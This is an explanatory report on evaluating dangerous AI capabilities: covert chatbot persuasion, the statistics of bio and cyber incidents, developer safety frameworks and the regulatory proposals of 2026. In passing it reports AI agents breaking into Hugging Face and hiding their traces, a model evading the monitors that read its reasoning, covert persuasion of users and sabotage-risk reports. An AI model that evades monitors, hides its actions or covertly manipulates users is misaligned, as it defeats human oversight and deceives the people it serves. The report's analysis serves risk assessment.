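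The open conversation moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 21 percentage points. Eight weeks of covert argument moved it by 1 point, with a 95% range from −1.6 to 3.7. On a more sensitive scale that combined three questions, the open effect was 0.36 standard deviations, roughly ten times the covert effect of 0.034.

Exposure accounts for part of the difference. The chatbot raised the policy in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of people in the covert group never saw it mentioned. Being in this group raised the share of people who heard the chatbot's assigned argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing the overall effect of 0.034 standard deviations by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 standard deviations on people who heard the argument only because they were in the group. Limited exposure therefore roughly halved the effect, but it does not explain the remaining fivefold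 difference. The covert arguments were much shorter, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 for the open arguments.

Timing may also have widened the gap. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately afterwards, when it was probably strongest, but many people in the covert group had last heard the argument days or weeks earlier. Among people who'd had an opening for the argument in the last 24 hours, the covert effect was nearly three times the average. Velez and colleagues warn against treating that comparison as causal, because participants' behaviour determined who was in the 24-hour group.

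A company could instruct its chatbot to argue harder, but people rated even the restrained version as more biased and were less willing to keep using it. The researchers also made persuasion easier by paying people to have at least ten conversations a week, choosing a topic on which opinions move easily, and adding economic news and suggested topics when there were too few openings for persuasion.

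Evaluators can't apply the 21-to-1 ratio to other dangers. A chatbot can act unnoticed only when its user brings up a suitable subject, but an agent that attacks servers doesn't need its victims' cooperation and can try thousands of servers in a day. Evaluators can still use the same method, measuring separately how often an ability reaches its target and how large its effect is when it does.

### What four years without an attack can show

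About four years have passed since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, without a publicly confirmed biological attack that used AI. This is reassuring, but less so than it sounds. If attacks happen independently at an average rate of *λ* a year, the chance of none in *T* years is

e^(−*λT*)

The chance of seeing no attacks falls to 5% when *λT* is about 3. With *T* equal to 4, the highest rate still compatible with the record at 95% confidence is about 0.75 attacks a year. The world could have faced an average of three attacks every four years and, with some luck, seen none.

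It would take 300 years without a catastrophe to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% a year. Righetti's estimate for GovAI put the yearly chance of a man-made epidemic at 0.15% without advanced AI and about 1% in a scenario with it. The chance of four years without such an epidemic is 99.4% at the lower rate and 96% at the higher one, so four such years should shift the odds between the two rates by only about 3%.

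The calculation also assumes a constant rate of attacks, although models have improved greatly. If the rate had doubled every year, four years without an attack would be consistent with up to 1.6 attacks in the latest year. If only models from the past six months could make a difference, the record would cover only half a year, and the upper limit would be six attacks a year. If investigators would recognise AI's part in only half of all attacks, each of these limits doubles.

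The absence of known attacks can still be strong evidence against the more extreme predictions. Someone who expected an average of two AI-assisted biological attacks a year from the end of 2022 would have put the chance of four years without one at about 0.03%. Either that prediction was wrong or attacks have happened without anyone recognising them.

### Learning from near misses and smaller incidents

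Attempts are more common than catastrophes, so evaluators can check estimates of them much sooner. The invented example of epidemic risk assumed that five people seriously try to cause an epidemic each year, which implies 20 attempts in four years. If the authorities detected and disclosed half of them, the public should have learned of about ten, and the chance of hearing of none would be about one in 22,000. A public record without any attempts would therefore be strong evidence against the assumed five attempts a year, but almost no evidence about the rate of epidemics. The disclosure rate is the weakest assumption in this check, because police and intelligence services may keep foiled plots secret.

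Near misses show which protection prevented the harm. Suppose 50 attacks on water companies get through every automatic defence, and an alert employee stops each one. This only shows that employees fail less than about 6% of the time. If AI makes such attacks a hundred times as common, a 2% failure rate, which is consistent with that record, would let 100 of the next 5,000 through.

Analysts can also estimate the rate of large losses from the rate of smaller ones. Many kinds of damage roughly follow a power law, in which the number of incidents above a given size falls by a fixed factor each time the size rises tenfold. Suppose 20 AI-assisted attacks a year cost more than $10 million each. If the number falls tenfold for each tenfold rise in cost, an attack costing over $1 billion would happen once every five years on average, but if it falls about 32-fold, one would happen every 50 years.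 Data on small incidents may fit both assumptions about equally well.

This method is also risky when large and small events have different causes. Past cases of data theft for ransom give some idea of how large the next one might be, but they are much less useful for estimating the harm from sabotage by a state at war. Smaller incidents help even less in biology, where a failed attempt may leave no trace and the first successful one could start an epidemic.

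### The argument that evaluations overstate danger

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) makes this argument for biology. It reviews studies in which people used a language model to plan a biological attack. An early study reported alarming results but did not compare using the model with using the internet alone. Two studies that made this comparison, with 45 and 100 participants, found no statistically significant benefit from the model. The paper also notes that a plan is only an early step, and cites estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the skills and access to materials to carry one out. It recommends that researchers study all the steps needed to cause harm instead of inferring danger from the information a model can provide.

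Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply similar reasoning to AI in general. Their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without resembling a separate species. In November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argued in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that the speed of human and organisational change limits the pace of transformation more than AI's abilities do. If they are right, tests of AI's abilities seldom measure the main constraint. Scores can then rise quickly while harm rises slowly, which gives society time to notice and respond.

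This explains the persuasion results and the small amount of recorded harm in biology well. It explains cyber attacks much less well, because tests indicated that agents could carry out long intrusions by themselves, and criminals were soon using them to do so. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) concede that they underestimated how quickly abilities could improve in this field and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They now think widespread AI-driven attacks may soon be possible and want urgent action.

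They also argue that recent events support another of their predictions, that dangerous behaviour will appear in small incidents before it can do serious damage. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they hid their traces badly, and the public reacted fiercely. This gives the prediction some support. But agents that hide better would produce fewer visible warnings, so a record of incidents involving clumsy agents can't show that the next kind of failure will be as easy to see.

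The biological evidence is also dated. The studies that Peppin and colleagues reviewed used models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, and later trials using written tasks found that newer models helped people a great deal. These results don't refute their paper, which covered the models of 2024 and left open what future ones might do, but they mean the paper isn't evidence that the models of 2026 are safe.

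### The argument that harm is only delayed

The opposing view is that harm lags behind ability and can then catch up abruptly. If a model has an 80% chance of completing each of an attack's ten steps, the whole attack succeeds 11% of the time. At 95% per step, it succeeds 60% of the time. An observer who counted only successful attacks would therefore see few until late in the models' development.

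Software also spreads quickly, so once one group has built a system that runs attacks, others can copy it. Attackers still mostly use models weaker than the best ones, and they could do considerably more as soon as a model as capable as the best became available without good safeguards. On this view, harm is low today mainly because of barriers that could disappear in a few months, and a developer that waits for damage before trusting its test results will react too late.

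The cyber record since November 2025 fits this argument well in one respect. Within about a year, the AI used in attacks went from needing human approval at each important stage to apparently needing none. The size of the harm fits the argument less well. Attackers have become far more capable, but the cases of 2026 are mostly espionage, theft and extortion, which were common before AI. If lack of ability had been the only thing preventing an attack that disabled a country's infrastructure, we might expect to have seen one by now.

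It also explains the persuasion results poorly. The researchers found no clear sign that the covert effect grew over the eight weeks, and people whose earlier conversations offered more openings heard more of the argument but were no more persuaded. That gap seems to reflect how people use chatbots, which a more capable model wouldn't necessarily change. In biology, the lag argument could be right, but it is compatible with any number of years without harm. Its supporters should say which barrier they expect to fall and how soon harm would follow.

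The two views imply different outcomes if a specific barrier is removed, for example if somebody publishes the weights of a model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview. If ability and access were the main limits, confirmed damage should rise sharply within months. If motives and institutions were the main limits, attempts might rise, but total losses would grow much more slowly. For now, the evidence on cyber intrusions fits the lag argument better, while the evidence on persuasion favours its critics. The biological record is too short to favour either.

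### What incident reports should record

A report that helps evaluators correct their estimates would cover each quantity in the formula for added harm, not just the number of successful attacks.

| Quantity to check | What the report should record |
|---|---|
| How many people try | Failed and abandoned attempts, and whether the person would have tried without AI |
| How often they get past safeguards | The model and version, how they got access, and what the filters blocked |
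| How much the model helps | Which steps the AI did, the person's own skill, and what they could have done with other tools |
| What stops attempts | The step at which the attack ended, and who or what ended it |
| Damage | Deaths, injuries, money lost and time to recover, in the same units every time |
| Quality of the evidence | Who established the AI's part, how, and how long after the event |

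Existing records fall well short of this. MIT uses a language model to classify reports submitted to the public AI Incident Database and to rate the severity of each incident across ten categories of harm. These ratings help estimate the damage term, but reporting is voluntary and the detail varies, so MIT advises users to treat any trends as indicative only.

Automatic labels can also contradict each other. *Chinese State-Sponsored Hackers Use Anthropic's Claude AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (OECD, 2025), an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor, classes the Claude espionage campaign as an incident because the breaches happened. The summary of another entry, *AI Accelerates Cybersecurity Threats and Vulnerability Exploits* (OECD, 2026), links hackers' use of AI, including Mythos Preview, to a surge in data breaches, but the explanation of the entry's label states that nobody had yet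 reported actual harm. Neither entry represents the OECD's official view. A researcher who counted such labels without reading the reports could easily get the wrong total.

Developers hold much better data on misuse than the public does. Anthropic based one analysis on 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, many times the number of public cases from that period. Counting accounts isn't the same as counting attacks, since one group may use dozens of accounts, but such records include failed attacks that victims never notice. Publishing the records in full could help attackers or expose victims, but companies could give them to a trusted body that removes duplicates and publishes the totals.

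With two reasonably independent sources, analysts can estimate how many attacks both have missed. Suppose a government agency knows of 100 attacks, a group of security firms knows of 80, and 40 appear on both lists. The agency has found half of the firms' attacks, so it has probably found about half of all attacks, which suggests a total of about 200. The two lists contain 140 different attacks, leaving about 60 that neither has recorded. If both sources tend to notice the same spectacular attacks, the number missing is higher.

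Evaluators should also publish their predictions before the incidents happen. A developer might state at release that it expects between two and ten confirmed intrusions with its model in the next year, with 90% confidence. If the actual number falls outside such ranges much more than one time in ten, the developer's estimates are too confident. It would take dozens of forecasts, across models and types of attack, to tell whether the developer's tests tend to exaggerate or understate the danger.

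## Deciding on release when the evidence is inconclusive

It may take years to learn whether a developer's tests exaggerate the danger, but the developer usually has only weeks to decide what to do with a finished model. It can release the model, release it with restrictions, keep it for internal use, delay until it has better evidence or safeguards, or stop developing it. Keeping a model internal prevents outsiders from misusing it but doesn't prevent harm the model causes by itself. For example, a research model that OpenAI never meant to release helped break into Hugging Face.

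### Capability thresholds in three frameworks

A *capability threshold* is a level of ability that a developer defines in advance, along with the protections required once a model reaches it. Defining the threshold early makes it harder for the developer to justify skipping a precaution when a product is ready to sell.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of capability. In biology, a model is "High" if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. It is "Critical" if it lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can produce a biological threat without human help once someone connects it to laboratory equipment. OpenAI won't release a High model until it judges that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development,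 and OpenAI commits to halting development until it has specified those safeguards. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and the company's leaders decide.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Google also sets lower "alert thresholds", designed to warn it if a model might reach the critical level before the next full assessment. After an alert, Google's experts judge how close the model is and plan a response. Google may consider what other public models can do when deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the latest version, objects that the company still relies on its own judgement with little outside accountability.

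GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's first policy committed the company to pausing if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. If a model could help people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic recommends that the model's developer give a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet that standard itself but doesn't guarantee it.

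Anthropic now commits to delaying in only two situations, both involving models that could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost or that have dramatically accelerated AI progress. Either Anthropic has a clear lead over its competitors, or it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that the risk is contained. Otherwise it would "strongly consider" a pause. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop alone, the least careful ones will set the pace. This concern is serious, but every developer can use the same argument to keep going. Anthropic also admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

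In December 2025, METR found that nine of twelve company policies include conditions for halting release, and eight include conditions for halting development. Deciding whether these conditions are met takes judgement, because a threshold such as "meaningful help" isn't defined by a test score.

### Releasing a model that might be over the threshold

Anthropic's earlier policy allowed it to release a model that was either far enough below the threshold for ordinary safeguards or above the threshold with stronger safeguards in place. In May 2025 the company had not established that Claude Opus 4 was above the threshold for helping novices with weapons, but it could not show that the model was far enough below it. It released the model with the stronger safeguards, which included filters for questions about such weapons and better protection against theft of the weights. OpenAI had already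 described one of its systems, without safeguards, as "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help. In July it treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm.

Active Site's laboratory trial that summer used models from the same period with their filters off, and novices with the models did no better on the main outcome than those without them. The companies may therefore have raised a false alarm, at least about novices doing laboratory work, though the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate. The precaution used computing power and probably blocked some legitimate questions from biologists, but it also gave the companies experience with filters before models improved further.

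OpenAI faced a more expensive version of this decision in August 2026. It announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level for cyber attacks. It paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent. The monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covered. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some training, prompted partly by the Hugging Face breach, and a longer hold on the largest planned training run.

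Further tests confirmed the suspicion. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the underlying computer. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement, and initially gave only a small group of testers access to its most advanced cyber abilities. In tests that tried to get past its safeguards, the model refused 91.5% of harmful cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining 8.5% would still have to get past OpenAI's other filters and monitoring.

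OpenAI was right to act before it had proof, but the case shows how much discretion a threshold leaves. The company continued some development under stricter controls and decided for itself when the safeguards were good enough. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had already argued that the framework "isn’t much of a commitment" on the level of assurance, and that OpenAI hadn't yet worked out its response to Critical models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that, when testers told it to, Astra could sometimes evade the monitors that read its reasoning, which were among the safeguards OpenAI relied on for the release.

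### What a false alarm and a miss cost

Suppose a precaution costs *C* and prevents a share *e* of the harm that a dangerous model would do, and *L* is the average size of that harm. If the probability that the model is dangerous is *p*, the precaution is worth its cost when

*p* > *C* / (*e* × *L*)

For example, filters might cost $50 million and prevent 80% of a $2 billion harm. They are worth installing if the chance that the model is dangerous is above about 3%. Cancelling the model might cost $1 billion, which is $950 million more than the filters, and would prevent only another $400 million of harm, so it wouldn't be worth it even if the model were certainly dangerous. But if the harm were $2 trillion, cancelling the model would be better than relying on the filters if that chance were above about 0.24%.

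A company that expected to pay for only 5% of the $2 billion in harm would find the filters worth their cost only if the chance of danger were above about 62%. A developer that considers only its own losses will therefore demand much stronger evidence of danger than the public would want.

Developers and regulators could follow any of four rules, which make different mistakes more likely.

| Rule | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a miss | Model it suits |
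|---|---|---|---|
| Act only on demonstrated danger | Low, because false alarms are rare | Very high if the first proof is an attack | A model well behind others that people have used safely for years |
| Act when nobody can rule danger out | Blocked legitimate work, monitoring costs, some delay | Harm that gets past the safeguards, or that testers wrongly ruled out | A hosted frontier model with workable safeguards |
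| Act at a safety margin below the feared level | Months of extra protection for a harmless model | High if abilities jump past the margin between tests | A fast-improving series of models that needs slow preparations, such as better security |
| Justify every assumption or halt | Loss of a useful model, and possibly a lead for less careful rivals | High if reviewers accept a persuasive but wrong argument | A frontier model with public weights, or one that works autonomously on AI research |

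Waiting for demonstrated danger is riskier than it sounds, because a convincing demonstration can take many months, as Active Site's trial did.

Acting whenever nobody can rule out danger avoids that wait, but this rule distinguishes less and less between models as tests saturate. Once nobody can rule out danger for any new frontier model, the rule always requires safeguards, and the important question is whether they work. Anthropic has moved in this direction on AI research. It still concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 was below its threshold, but because that judgement had become so subjective, it also published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. It had promised such reports for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

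Someone has to choose the size of a safety margin. Suppose a developer fears a model that can reliably complete cyber attacks that take an expert 40 hours, and it tests every six months. At AISI's estimated rate of progress, the length of task that models can complete grows about 2.4-fold between tests, so the alert threshold should be about 17 hours. If the test might also understate ability sevenfold, as AISI's tests may have done at their smallest token budget, the threshold should be 2.4 hours, which many harmless models would reach.

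Anthropic once required a sixfold margin in effective compute, but dropped this requirement in 2024 because the science of evaluation couldn't support a precise margin. Google still uses a margin, but may change an alert threshold after a model reaches it if the model seems far from the critical level. Changing the threshold is reasonable when it was badly placed, but the same option lets a company under pressure remove an inconvenient warning.

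Barnett and Thiergart propose that developers must justify every assumption or halt. If regulators applied this rule strictly today, it would probably stop most frontier development, because nobody can yet justify a claim that testers have found every way a state or an autonomous model could cause harm. For a hosted model, taking precautions when danger can't be ruled out seems a better balance, provided that outsiders can test the safeguards. The stricter rule makes more sense for decisions that a developer can't reverse.

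### Decisions that a developer can reverse

A company that hosts a model can add filters, limit access or withdraw the model if new evidence shows that it is dangerous, but nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded.

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and a dangerous model would do $1 billion of harm a year. If the developer hosts the model and would find and fix any problem after three months, the expected harm is $25 million. If the developer publishes the weights and people use them for three years, the expected harm is $300 million, 12 times as much. Publishing a model's weights should therefore require stronger evidence of safety than hosting it.

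OpenAI counts publishing an existing model's weights as a change that can require a new assessment. Google may accept weaker security for a model's weights if it judges that the benefits of releasing them openly outweigh the risks. Researchers can study an open model, for example, and defenders can run it on private data. But Google would be basing a permanent decision partly on its own estimate of the benefits.

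Some mistakes can't be reversed even when the developer hosts the model. Users keep any instructions or attack software the model has already produced, and thieves keep stolen weights. Once hospitals or banks depend on a model, withdrawing it can also cause harm, so a company may hesitate. Developers can limit these problems by releasing a model to small groups first, as OpenAI did with Astra's cyber abilities. This helps only if the company watches for misuse and decides beforehand what would make it stop the release.

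### Acting too early or too late

The International AI Safety Report describes an "evidence dilemma" that governments face as well as developers. If they act on early evidence, they may impose costly rules that turn out to be useless, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, the harm may happen before they act.

Early rules can set the wrong triggers for safeguards. The first version of Anthropic's policy required stronger safeguards once a model could survive and spread without human help. Anthropic later decided that this ability, at the level it had first chosen, didn't justify them, and made it a reason for further testing instead. Such a mistake may take a legislature years to correct, while a company can do it in a few months.

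Waiting for clear evidence is also risky, because laws take time to write. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. Suppose a government begins writing a law when the evidence becomes clear, and the law takes effect two years later. If the length of cyber tasks that models can complete kept doubling every 4.7 months, it would grow about 34-fold in that time.

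Governments could reduce both risks by passing the legal powers early but making their use depend on later evidence, as Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) proposes. They would first be able to demand information and tests, then require safeguards and set conditions on release, and finally restrict computing power if necessary. They wouldn't need a new law for each step, but the dilemma remains because somebody still has to judge when the evidence is strong enough to take the next one.

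### The proposals of late 2026

In his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for laws requiring risk assessments and outside testing, with evaluators working inside the companies. Under his proposal, the government could block risky training, and a company would have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic already follows a 14-day version of this waiting period.

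The length of the waiting period determines what evidence testers can gather. Fourteen days is enough for most bottleneck tests. Ninety days would cover the laboratory part of an uplift trial like Active Site's, but not the months of analysis that followed. A waiting period would therefore help testers most if they had prepared the trial in advance and had access to the model from the first day.

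David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. The term means that an industry, or its largest companies, shapes regulation to suit itself. In October, Sacks had objected more specifically to a bill that he said Anthropic had written. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that the bill would treat any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations as a frontier model, and that Sacks expects this threshold eventually to cover many startups. This is a good argument against a fixed threshold, because computing gets cheaper every year. Lawmakers could raise the threshold over time or cover only the most capable models. It is a weaker argument against outside testing, which would also slow Anthropic's own releases.

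According to Saunders (2026), in *AIPolitics 29*, when Amodei first called for a slowdown in September, Sacks replied that the leading companies could slow down without anyone's permission. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, also opposed a moratorium, warned about China and said that companies were responsible for making their products safe. A company can slow down alone, but it then loses ground to rivals that don't, which is why Anthropic stopped promising to do so. A law would solve this problem among American companies but not between America and China.

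Microsoft wants mandatory government testing before release, but only for models at the "true frontier". It also wants limits on AI systems that build better AI systems without meaningful human oversight, and these limits would tighten as the systems become more autonomous. Government testers may have classified knowledge of weapons and attackers that a company lacks. But they will face the same problems as other testers, including saturated tests and models that recognise when they are being tested, so passing a mandatory test wouldn't prove that a model is safe.

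The American proposals face political obstacles. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) points out that any bill must survive a presidential veto. It argues for light regulation that addresses the main concerns without sacrificing innovation.

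The European Union already has stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models itself, restrict their sale and fine their providers. It has begun asking OpenAI and Anthropic about their security. Developers that follow its Code of Practice, which METR quotes, are asked to define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached, so they can't rely only on thresholds that their models have already passed.

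California's law SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. This makes a company's promises enforceable, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less. OpenAI (2026) has published a separate document explaining how its practices fit the Californian and European rules.

### A checklist for judging an assessment

A reader of someone else's assessment can ask one question about each step of the work:

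1. Threat: which attacker did the evaluators have in mind, and what did they think would stop that attacker?
2. Version: did they test the same weights, tools and safeguards that people will use?
3. Elicitation: was the model's score still rising when they stopped?
4. Validity: how did they check for memorised answers, cheating and signs that the model recognised the test?
5. Test conditions: what could a real attacker do that limits on time, access or internet use ruled out in the test?
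6. Uplift: how large an effect could the trial have missed?
7. Risk estimate: which guess changes the result most, and what evidence supports it?
8. Real harm: what did the developer predict would happen after earlier releases, and what did happen?
9. Decision: what evidence would make the developer restrict or withdraw the model, and could it still do so?
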